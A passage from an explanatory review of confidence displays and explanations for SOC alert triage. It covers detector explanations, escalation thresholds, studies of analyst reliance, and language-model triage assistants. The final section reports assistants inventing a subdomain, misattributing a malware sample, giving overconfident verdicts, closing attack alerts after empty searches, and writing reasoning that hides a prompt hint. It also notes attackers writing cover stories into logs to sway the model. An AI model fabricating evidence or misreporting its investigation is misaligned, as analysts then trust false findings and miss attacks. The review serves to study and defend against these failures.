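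Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on one attack from a 2018 exercise, in which a web server started a command shell. Removing the edge between the server and the shell lowered the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert. Removing either of two other highly ranked edges lowered the score by 52% or 41% and also cancelled the alert, while removing two low-ranked edges lowered it by 3% or less. For one of the three methods, they report a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. These are good results, but they come from a single attack, and removing the first edge leaves a shell in the graph that nothing started.

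The explanations were also unstable. A slightly different starting point could lead a method to select different edges when the graph contained several routes to the same event. Dhanuka and Rastogi therefore added a method that learns a range of plausible values for each edge's importance. Suppose two edges both have an average importance of 0.6, but one ranges from 0.55 to 0.65 and the other from 0.1 to 1. The detector clearly relies on the first edge, while the second may matter in only some of the plausible explanations.

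PROVEX calculates this uncertainty but, according to the paper, leaves it out of the analyst's report, so both edges would look equally important. The paper is inconsistent on this, because a sample of the output includes a variance for one edge. Dhanuka and Rastogi leave four tasks to future work: displaying uncertainty, measuring stability, comparing with randomly chosen edges and running a formal user study. The reported comprehensiveness and sufficiency also don't cover the method that calculates the uncertainty.

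Faithful explanations can also make a false alarm look justified. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some rare but harmless events, and PROVEX correctly highlighted what was unusual about them. An analyst who mistook what was important to the model for evidence of an attack could waste time on such an alert instead of closing it and telling the modeler that the detector was oversensitive.

### When attackers can influence or see an explanation

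Attackers can manipulate explanations as well as verdicts. Warnecke and colleagues reviewed the published attacks and gave all six explanation methods they evaluated the lowest rating for resistance. They note that these attacks require access to parts of the system and would need more work to apply to programs, where a small change can stop the code from running. The practical risk to a SOC is therefore uncertain, but an explanation can't independently prove that an input is safe.

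An explanation can also leak what a detector relies on and, in some cases, information about the model or its training data. The SOC can give detailed attributions to the modeler and show less to anyone outside the team, especially if outsiders can submit files and receive explanations.

### Who receives the explanation, and when a readable model is better

*SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers on explanations in security and classified 75 of them by whether the explanation was for model users (such as SOC analysts), model designers or adversaries. Of these papers, 58% aimed to help users and about 22% aimed to help designers. Six treated users and designers as the same person, and 17 didn't specify a recipient. Only 14% included a user study, and the median study had eight participants.

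Which test matters most depends on who will use the explanation. A modeler looking for shortcuts in the detector needs a faithful explanation and can work through a long list of features. An analyst needs one that is faithful, short and in terms that relate to the alert. Faithfulness has to be tested separately from whether analysts understand or approve of an explanation, because neither result establishes the other.

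A readable model avoids part of the problem because people can follow its actual calculation instead of relying on a second method to approximate it. Nadeem and colleagues recommend considering such models and warn that explanations of opaque ones can mislead even their designers. Readable models are especially attractive when someone must formally justify a verdict. For example, Nadeem and colleagues note that courts don't accept a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can explain how it relates to the case.

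Even a readable type of model, such as a decision tree, is hard to follow if it has thousands of branches or if its features have meaningless names. One of the domain classifiers that Drichel and Meyer studied uses 360 trees, up to 43 levels deep, with 76 features. Each tree consists of simple rules, but nobody could follow the vote of all 360 during alert triage.

A small model may detect fewer attacks than a large one, and it can also learn shortcuts, though they are easier to spot. Before working on explanations for a neural network, a modeler can train a small tree or a simple rule on the same data and compare the two on later attacks. If the small model detects nearly as many attacks at the same false-positive rate, the SOC may not need the neural network.

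## Showing confidence and explanations to the analyst

An analyst who opens an alert has to close it or escalate it. A confidence score or an explanation is useful if it helps the analyst make that choice correctly in the time available. The best starting point for deciding what to show is therefore the consequences of closing a real attack and of escalating a false alarm.

### The probability at which to escalate

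Let p be the probability that an alert is malicious. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing an attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of escalating something harmless. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

| Cost of a miss, in false escalations | Escalate above |
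|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

If missing an attack is 20 times as bad as a false escalation, an alert that is 95% likely to be harmless is still worth escalating.

Errors in the displayed probability matter most near the escalation threshold. Suppose a missed attack costs 20 units, a false escalation costs one, and the display shows 3% for an alert whose true probability is 9%. The analyst expects closing the alert to cost 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 and escalating it to cost 0.97, so they close it. The true expected costs are 1.8 and 0.91, so they should have escalated. If the display showed 60% for an alert with a true probability of 90%, the error would be five times as large, but the analyst would escalate either way. A reliability diagram with ten equal bins would hide the harmful error, because 3% and 9% both fall in the lowest bin. The modeler needs narrower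 bins around the SOC's threshold.

In the worked example at the start, 8.3% of the alerts were malicious. If missing a malicious alert is 20 times as bad as escalating a benign one, an alert is worth escalating when its chance of being malicious is above about 4.8%. An analyst who knew nothing else about those alerts should therefore escalate all of them. A display saves work only if it gives the analyst good reason to believe that some alerts fall below that threshold.

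The formula needs costs that few organisations know, and they differ from machine to machine. On the server that manages everyone's logins, a missed attack might do as much harm as 100 false escalations, but on a spare test laptop it might do only as much as 5. An alert with a 6% probability of being a real attack is then worth escalating on the server and closing on the laptop. The formula also assumes that the SOC has time to investigate everything above the threshold. If it doesn't, each false escalation also delays the investigation of a real attack, which raises C_false.

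### A simulation without analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose building this threshold into the display. The analyst would see a recalibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate or close. They simulated the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of labelled network traffic, and treated each flow in the test set as one alert. They scored the flows with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and with a random forest. They set a penalty of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false escalation, so the threshold was 1/11, or 9.1%.

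No analysts took part. A fixed rule stood in for the analyst in each of three conditions:

- **Baseline:** the display shows only the verdict, and the rule escalates at a raw score of 0.5 or more.
- **Misaligned:** the display shows the raw score, and the rule escalates at 0.7 or more.
- **Aligned:** the display shows all three new elements, and the rule escalates at a recalibrated probability of 9.1% or more, or if the uncertainty label is "high".

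| Model and condition | Missed attacks | False escalations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

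Compared with the baseline, the aligned rule cut the cost by a factor of about 6 for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest. These reductions are large, but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that the aligned rule still had the lowest cost at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1.

The simulation supports using a lower threshold when misses carry a high penalty. It doesn't show that a confidence display changes what analysts do, because Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed the change. Their baseline and misaligned rules use the same raw scores and differ only in the threshold. They set the misaligned threshold at 0.7 to represent people who escalate only when the confidence looks high. For the random forest, the misaligned rule had a slightly lower penalty than the baseline, although they describe it as worse in their discussion.

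It is also unclear how much recalibration helped, since the 9.1% threshold wasn't tested on the raw scores. The uncertainty label had no effect because it reads "high" for probabilities between 45% and 55%, and the rule already escalates everything above 9.1%. To make a difference, the label would have to mark alerts just below the threshold, such as those between 5% and 9%.

A comparison with a policy of escalating every alert would also help. That policy incurs a penalty of one unit for each benign flow, so it would beat the aligned rule for logistic regression if the test set contained fewer than 43,256 benign flows.

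Chowdhury and Tanvir also describe an experiment with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but they leave it to future work. Each person would judge the same alerts under all three conditions while the researchers recorded decisions, times and the cost of errors. The plan has two weaknesses. People may remember alerts they have already seen, and the aligned display adds three things at once, so the experiment couldn't show which of them helped.

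### What each display lets the analyst decide

| Display | Invented example | What it helps the analyst decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "6% likely to be malicious" | Whether the alert is above the threshold | Looks precise even when it isn't |
| Band | "Medium" | Which alerts to open first | Can mix alerts from both sides of the threshold |
| Frequency | "12 of 200 similar alerts were malicious" | Whether the alert is above the threshold, and how good the evidence is | Depends on which alerts count as similar |
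| Deferral flag | "Unlike the training data" | Whether to disregard the score | Gives no verdict |
| Feature list | "Packed; contacts an unknown server" | Which facts to check | Gives no probability |
| Counterfactual | "No alert if this address were not on the threat list" | Which fact would overturn the verdict | Describes the model, which may be wrong |
| Similar past cases | "Three earlier alerts from this server were backups" | Whether the activity is known and harmless | Repeats any mistakes in the old labels |

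Confidence bands work best when the escalation threshold is a boundary between two of them. A "low" band from 0% to 10% would group alerts of 3% and 9% together, even though at 20 to 1, which puts the threshold at about 5%, the analyst should close the first and escalate the second.

A frequency is more informative to the analyst than a percentage because it includes the sample size. Both 12 out of 200 and 120 out of 2,000 are 6%, but by Wilson's formula their 95% intervals run from 3.5% to 10.2% and from 5.0% to 7.1%. Only the larger sample's interval is entirely above 4.8%.

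Feature lists and counterfactuals don't show how likely an alert is to be correct. An analyst who reads that a program is packed still has to know how many harmless programs are packed. But these displays can shorten an investigation by giving the analyst something to check. If a counterfactual shows that an alert depends on an address being on the threat list, and the address is there by mistake, the analyst may be able to close the alert in seconds. Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs for this reason. They also list the usual obstacles to using explanations: poor integration with the analysts' other tools, formats that don't correspond to security concepts, and delays during live investigations.

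Similar cases can also come from outside the detector's own history. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (2021), a case study of a Fortinet product, describes analysts who were wary of machine-learning alerts. It proposes showing each of these alerts beside the most similar alert from a rule that the analysts had configured themselves and so would already understand. The proposal is reasonable but untested, and it would work less well in a SOC where the person who wrote the rule has left.

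According to *SoK*, the review of more than 300 papers, some analysts are contractually required to review every alert. Their display can therefore reorder or group alerts, but it can't hide any.

### What practitioners ask for

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners and showed them four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar examples and the history of the file or address. The participants thought that existing explanations, such as highlighted features, helped them check whether a model was working. They also wanted context to help them understand the event and decide what to do next. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what. Some participants worried that explanations would overload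 or mislead analysts.

One researcher in the study said that a verdict with 72% confidence makes security people nervous, because they want a definite answer. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, 72% is about 15 times the threshold for escalating, so the decision is easy. The analyst can't see this from the percentage alone. Showing the recommended action beside it might make this clear, and is probably the part of Chowdhury and Tanvir's proposal most worth testing on people.

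*Survey Perspective* (Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable view of confidence scores. Respondents highly valued both the scores and attack attribution, which links an alert to a known attacker, technique or past incident. They preferred charts to long text and liked the idea of asking a chatbot about an alert. This evidence is weak, however. Some of the 236 responses came from generative AI, and the paper doesn't state how many remained after three researchers screened them. It also doesn't report how many respondents expressed each preference.

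Neither study is mainly about the people who triage alerts. Of the 18 people Mink and colleagues interviewed, seven were managers and only two had the title of security analyst. The study's supplement lists alert analysis as a task for only four of them.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. Of the 20 survey respondents, 17 agreed that keeping track of the network's state helps them judge alerts, and nobody disagreed. Eleven said they sometimes rely on experience and intuition to detect attacks instead of watching alerts. From the interviews, they concluded that a good alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. Much of the context concerns the organisation, such as its working hours, and a list of the model's features may not include it.

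What analysts say about a tool can differ from how well they use it. The six Navy analysts in the study by Oesch and colleagues made no negative comments when asked whether they would use the anomaly detector Situ in their own SOC. Yet only one claimed to understand how it calculated its scores, and most of what the group reported as malicious was harmless. One analyst ignored high anomaly scores if the connection had transferred little data, although an attacker's commands can be very short. Experience didn't seem to help. An analyst with two months on the job and another with five years each identified three of the attacker's actions with Situ, and each was wrong in half of their conclusions. Six people are too few to rule out an effect of experience, but a SOC shouldn't assume that senior analysts will read an unfamiliar score correctly.

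### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both.

Alahmadi and colleagues recount a possible case of under-reliance at the American retailer Target in 2013. A malware detector that the company had recently bought for $1.6 million raised an alarm when attackers broke in. The SOC in Bangalore escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action, and the attackers stole customers' credit card data. Distrust of the alarm may have been why the Minneapolis SOC didn't act. The security staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically.

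Agreement with the detector can't distinguish good reliance from bad. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, use two measures from earlier research that compare a person's verdicts before and after seeing the AI's advice:

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the correct AI verdict / cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

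RSR = cases in which the person kept the correct verdict / cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 20 alerts, and the detector is right about 14 of them. Both are initially wrong about 5 of those 14 and right about 4 of the other 6, so each starts with 13 correct verdicts. Ana then switches to the detector's verdict in 4 of the 5 cases where she should and in 3 of the 4 where she shouldn't. Ben switches in 3 of the 5 cases where he should and in none of the 4 where he shouldn't.

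| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| RSR | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Final agreement with the detector | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct final verdicts | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Ana agrees with the detector more often, but Ben makes fewer mistakes. Someone who looked only at agreement, or asked the two how much they trusted the detector, would probably conclude that the display worked better for Ana.

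A SOC also needs to compute these measures separately for malicious and benign alerts. Rejecting a correct "malicious" verdict could do 20 times as much harm as rejecting a correct "benign" one, but both lower the RAIR by the same amount.

### Four explanation styles in a security dashboard

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared explanation styles with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students who had a background in IT security. Participants decided whether each alert was a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. The dashboard showed them an AI recommendation with one of four explanations:

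- a confidence bar
- two or three sentences of written reasons
- a counterfactual, in some cases with sliders for changing the inputs
- a hybrid, which showed the confidence bar and revealed the written reasons on request

Everyone judged four alerts with each style, in varying order. Workload and trust come from questionnaires with scales from 0 to 100.

| | Confidence | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
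|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and the counterfactual both led to significantly more correct decisions than the confidence bar or the written reasons alone. The difference between the two was not significant, but the hybrid required less effort. A counterfactual took only 4.5 seconds longer than written reasons, or 75 minutes over 1,000 alerts. Of the participants, 42% reported that they glanced at the confidence bar but rarely inspected the details.

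This is the most relevant of the three human studies because half the participants were analysts, but every condition included an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of them was better than none. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but the questionnaire measures how much people trusted the AI, not whether they trusted it at the right times. The count of changed decisions doesn't measure this either, since it includes changes from right to wrong. The paper doesn't report separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations, which would be needed to measure over-reliance.

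Novices tended to accept the written explanations uncritically, while several practitioners hesitated to trust unstructured prose. The paper does not report accuracy separately for analysts and students, so this difference is only an observation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.

### A dashboard and a chatbot for drone alerts

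Nguyen and colleagues measured over-reliance directly. They recruited 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning and divided them equally into three groups. Nothing in the study suggests they were SOC analysts. Each person checked 20 alerts from an intrusion detector for drones.

One group saw only the detector's verdict. Another had a dashboard with attributions, counterfactuals, plots of how features affect the predictions, and a tool for trying out changes. The last group asked questions of a chatbot, which ran the same explanation methods and described the results in prose. The researchers chose 14 alerts that the detector got right and 6 that it got wrong. They also made its stated confidence a poor guide to whether it was right, so that people would have to look at the other evidence.

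| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct final verdicts | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy. However, someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have been right 70% of the time. The chatbot group did about as well, and the dashboard group did slightly better.

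The chatbot's low RSR is the most worrying result. When people were initially right and the detector was wrong, those with the chatbot kept their correct verdict only 11% of the time on average. They still rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted it about equally (4.23 against 4.20). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier to accept the advice without checking the evidence.

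The size of this effect is uncertain. RSR depends on at most six alerts per person, and the results varied widely within each group. The significance tests compare all three groups together, so they don't establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. The test statistic for RSR, 38.26, also looks too large, since a rough calculation from the reported averages and standard deviations gives about 10. This could be because the analysis treated several results from the same person as independent. A value of 10 would still be significant, but it would be weaker evidence than the reported value.

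### Showing uncertainty to lay people

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked whether people trust a model more when they see a plot of its uncertainty than when they see plain accuracy figures. They analysed answers from 196 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The models recognised handwritten digits, and participants rated the models but did not use them to make decisions.

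One group of 96 people saw only accuracy figures. The other group of 100 also saw a plot marking which images the model was certain or uncertain about, with some of the images beside it. The plot produced no significant difference in satisfaction with the explanation (p = 0.248) or in trust (p = 0.933). The paper describes a difference in mistrust as significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the study's significance threshold of 0.05.

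People who saw the plots did put more trust in the model that the researchers had designed to look better. It had fewer uncertain images, and the ones it marked as uncertain really were hard to read. When asked what had influenced them most, 36 people said the number of uncertain images and 29 said whether the labels made sense. Counting uncertain images is a risky way to judge a detector. Several of the Android detectors discussed earlier misjudged unfamiliar apps with high confidence, so their plots would have looked reassuring.

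The study asked laypeople to judge digit recognisers, so it provides little evidence about analysts with a queue of alerts. It is still a useful warning that a more elaborate display of uncertainty may not help its readers. Some participants found the shading behind the plot confusing, and many of those without a background in AI were uncomfortable with the plain accuracy figures as well.

### Informing or persuading

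The case for explanations is strongest when they contain a fact the analyst can check. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, for example, one entry in the asset database was enough to settle the case of the vulnerability scan. An explanation that pointed the analyst to that entry could save time without requiring any trust in the model. The counterfactual results in the Rajhans study also fit this view, since a counterfactual states the fact the verdict depends on.

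The argument against showing explanations is that people may find them convincing whether or not the verdict is right. Any detector can list the features that contributed most to a false alarm, and a language model can turn that list into a plausible story. Even a faithful explanation can make a false alarm convincing, as with the rare but harmless events that KAIROS flagged.

The two cases make different predictions. If an explanation informs people, they should accept more correct verdicts and fewer wrong ones. If it only persuades them, they should accept more of both. Nguyen and colleagues don't report these acceptance rates, but the rates follow from the figures for agreement and accuracy if every alert required a simple yes or no:

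| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 70% | 70% | 80% |

On these estimates, the dashboard and the chatbot were equally helpful in getting people to recognise correct verdicts, but only the chatbot led them to accept more wrong ones. The dashboard group's lower RSR can still be consistent with no overall rise in accepted wrong verdicts if the dashboard also led some people to reject wrong verdicts they had initially shared, because RSR doesn't count those cases.

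The benefit also depends on how often the detector is right. In the drone study, 70% of its verdicts were correct, so a display that only increased agreement with the detector would raise accuracy. In the worked example at the start, where most alerts were false, a display that persuaded analysts to believe every alert would help them catch attacks but also make them escalate nearly 10,000 harmless events.

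A display can give the analyst reasons to doubt the verdict as well as reasons to accept it. Rajhans recommends stating when the training data lacked a type of device, and showing evidence against a threat beside the evidence for it. For example, a high probability of attack might appear with a note that the machine has made no attempt to reach others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people complete a step before they accept a verdict, such as matching the AI's claim to a trend in a plot when the model's confidence is low. Neither study tested its suggestion separately. Ten extra seconds on each of 1,000 alerts would add almost three hours, so a SOC would probably reserve such a step for alerts near the threshold.

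### Testing a display before using it

Since none of this evidence comes from analysts working through their own alerts with and without an explanation, a SOC has good reason to run its own test. It could proceed as follows:

1. The modeler selects past alerts with settled labels, including some that the detector got wrong. Closed events that later turned out to be attacks are especially valuable.
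2. Analysts give a verdict on each alert before they see the detector's output.
3. Half of the analysts then see the output alone, and the other half see it with the new display. They swap for a second set of alerts.
4. The modeler records the final verdicts and the time taken, and counts missed attacks and false escalations separately.
5. The modeler multiplies each count by its cost and compares the totals, along with the RAIR and RSR.

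A small SOC can detect only large effects this way. If ten analysts each saw the detector give wrong verdicts on six cases they had initially judged correctly, and kept half of their correct answers, the 95% interval for the RSR would run from about 38% to 62%. That interval is too narrow, because decisions by the same analyst aren't independent. The test may also make analysts unusually careful, because they know someone is checking their answers and they have to commit to a verdict first. Repeating a few of the measurements some months after deployment would show whether analysts still check the evidence once the display has become routine.

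## Inspecting the verdicts of language-model assistants

Some SOCs now use a language model, a program trained to continue text, as an assistant for alert triage. The assistant reads an alert, chooses which logs to search, reads the results and writes a verdict with its reasons. The verdict can be wrong because of what the assistant searched for, how it interpreted the results or what it wrote. The assistant also gathers different evidence for each alert, and may do so even for the same alert on a second run. A file detector, by contrast, extracts the same features from every file, so the modeler can calibrate its score and remove features one at a time.

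### How a written verdict goes wrong

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant inside a university SOC and compared its draft reports with the ones analysts filed. In one case, the alert concerned a suspicious pattern of domain names, and the assistant's draft listed an invented subdomain that fitted the pattern but appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from real findings, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it had come from.

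In another case the assistant drew a wrong inference from real records. A computer had contacted a harmless service that shows visitors their own IP address. Some password-stealing malware uses such services, so the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background. The assistant looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the computer.

Missed log entries are harder to notice because the text doesn't mention them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that investigated one request from an attacker's scan of a web server. The assistant searched for the requested address, which occurred only once in the scan, so it found only the original alert, which it closed. Searching for the machine that sent the request would probably have revealed the rest of the scan.

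Sometimes the fact needed to judge an alert is not in any log. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a SOC manager's account of a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the backup schedule.

### Stated percentages

The simplest confidence signal is a percentage that the model writes beside its verdict. In one investigation by Tsegai and colleagues, the assistant reported with 95% confidence that seven successful email logins were an attack, but they were harmless. One case can't show that such percentages are unreliable in general, but the modeler can check them with a reliability diagram, as with any other score.

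In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a rule that closes an alert if the model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7. On simulated logs, the model removed 90% of the false positives it examined, but it also left analysts with no alert for 31–44% of the attacks. Attackers could increase that share by writing cover stories into log fields they controlled.

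Canale then sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close the others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. The model missed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge in three simulations, and missed four in three new simulations. The restrictions clearly helped, but we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the higher confidence threshold.

### Token probabilities

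A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the model outputs only "malicious" or "benign", the probability of that output can serve as a score. This stops working when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written "the evidence points to an attack, so the answer is", the next token is almost certain, however bad the reasoning was. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) found that this probability was far too high for both right and wrong verdicts.

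Khanna and colleagues at the security vendor CrowdStrike used analyst-labelled alerts from Windows computers. They first asked a language model with no training for the task to judge whether each verdict was correct, but its confidence hardly varied, so no threshold could pick out the reliable verdicts. They then trained a model for the task and used validation data to choose a threshold at which 98.0% of the alerts it would close were benign. In the following test week, only 90.8% were benign. A SOC that closed 1,000 alerts at this threshold would expect 20 of them to be malicious, but 92 would be. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, it would be better to escalate all 1,000 than to close them.

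The paper's main comparison is with a model trained to output only a label:

| System, in the test week | Closed alerts that were benign | Benign alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, strict threshold | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Label only, looser threshold | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| Written reasoning and trained judge, strict threshold | 90.8% | 64.8% |

Khanna and colleagues present the rise from 21.8% to 64.8% as a gain of 43 percentage points, but the new system also closed a much larger share of malicious alerts, and the label-only model did about as well with a looser threshold. The advantage is more convincing for malicious verdicts. With about 99% of those verdicts correct, the new system identified 53.0% of the malicious alerts, compared with 34.7% for the label-only model.

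### Agreement across repeated runs

The modeler can also run the assistant several times on the same alert, with some randomness in how it generates text, and compare the verdicts. Suppose seven of ten runs return "malicious" and three return "benign". The entropy (0 if all the runs agree, 1 if they split evenly) is

H = −0.7 × log₂(0.7) − 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits

Seven "malicious" verdicts in ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often this assistant would return "malicious" for this alert. They do not mean that the alert has a 70% chance of being malicious.

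As with an ensemble of networks, agreement between runs does not prove that a verdict is correct. Suppose an attacker's login appears only in the log for remote connections, and all ten runs search only the email log. Every run reads the same harmless records and returns "benign", so the entropy is 0 even though the verdict is wrong. Repeating the same search more times would not help. In the web server scan case, three agents (language models with separate instructions) were supposed to check one another, but they all agreed because they had the same incomplete evidence.

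Comparing the runs' searches as well as their verdicts is therefore useful. If the three runs that disagreed had read a log that the other seven had not, an analyst should look at that log first.

### Semantic entropy

Runs can reach the same verdict with different explanations. Suppose four of the seven "malicious" runs attribute the login to a stolen password and the other three to malware on a laptop, while the three "benign" runs attribute it to an employee's business trip. The ten explanations are all worded differently. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of log₂(10) = 3.32 bits, but much of this comes only from differences in phrasing.

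Semantic entropy removes that variation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) credits the method to Farquhar and colleagues and describes three steps, which work as follows in the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses:

1. The modeler samples several answers to the same question.
2. Another language model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other.
3. The modeler calculates the entropy from p_k, the share of answers in group k:

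   H = −Σ p_k × log₂(p_k)

With groups of four, three and three, the semantic entropy is 1.57 bits, higher than the 0.88 bits for the verdicts because the "malicious" runs give different causes. The difference in cause matters to the SOC because a stolen password and an infected laptop need different responses. The method works best on a narrow question, such as what caused the login, because two full reports rarely imply each other in every detail.

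Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, although *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to get the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) warns that semantic entropy is ineffective in some situations. Semantic entropy can't reveal a mistake that every run makes, so ten runs with the same wrong explanation would score 0. These are general methods for language models, and a SOC would have to test whether they predict errors on its own alerts.

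### Tracing claims to log lines

Since none of these signals can confirm a fact, someone has to compare the text with the records:

1. The analyst splits the verdict into separate factual claims.
2. The analyst links each claim to the log line or lookup that supports it. This is faster if the assistant has to cite record numbers.
3. The analyst marks claims that have no record, and claims that go beyond what the record shows.
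4. The analyst reads the searches in order, checking the source, the time period and the number of results for each.
5. The modeler compares the assistant's verdicts with the final labels on closed cases, separately for each type of alert.

Suppose an assistant closes an alert about a large night-time transfer as a routine backup:

| Claim | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Server 4 sent 40 GB at 02:10 | One firewall log line | Supported |
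| The destination belongs to the backup provider | None | Possibly invented |
| The transfer happens every night | One transfer in a 24-hour search | Goes beyond the record |
| Nobody logged in unexpectedly | An empty search for logins to server 14 | Wrong server searched |

The last row shows why the analyst needs to see the searches. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or only that the search was wrong. Tsegai and colleagues found that assistants often closed alerts after such results. One design, which chose each search after reading the previous result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some. Across the five designs they tested, 1,148 investigations closed an alert without finding any records, and 211 of those (18%) concerned attacks. A display could flag these closures automatically, but it would not flag another 391 investigations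 that found records and still missed an attack.

The assistant's explanation can't replace this check, because a model's written reasoning may not show what drove its verdict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Asking the assistant to review its own work can also make its verdicts worse. In one of the designs, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

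The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built displays every search and its raw result, so the analyst can see which query produced a claim. The researchers later added screenshots of the pages that the assistant looked up, which the text-only model could not have made up. The median share of draft text that reached the final reports rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but only three tickets came before the change. A screenshot can't show whether the assistant drew the right conclusion or missed another source.

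No controlled study appears to have tested a visual tool for inspecting language-model verdicts in a SOC. Tsegai and colleagues built a record of all searches, claims and challenges, but left testing it with analysts to future work.

Comparing verdicts by alert type can reveal an error that is easy to fix. The university's assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which fires when a device uses a certain tunnelling service. Students there often use such tunnels, but the assistant had no tool that could tell it so. Adding this fact to its instructions would probably remove most of these uncertain verdicts, but an attacker who used the same service would then attract less attention.

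The modeler should keep the original drafts for this comparison. On 26 of the 108 tickets in the study, analysts deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report.

### Tests on alerts with known answers

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave each assistant 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. All the assistants used GPT-4.1 and could search the same logs. The table shows three of the five common designs and AIDA, the system the researchers developed afterwards.

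| Design | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with up to three searches | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| Verdict revised after checking questions | 70.2% | 33,438 |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 33,942 |

In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge decides. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the five common designs do. AIDA sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, while those designs sent 8.5–14.0%.

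The debate between agents probably explains little of the improvement in detection. On a subset of 300 alerts, the agent that proposes verdicts found 92.6% of the attack alerts by itself, the same share as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the other agents reduced false alarms from five to one.

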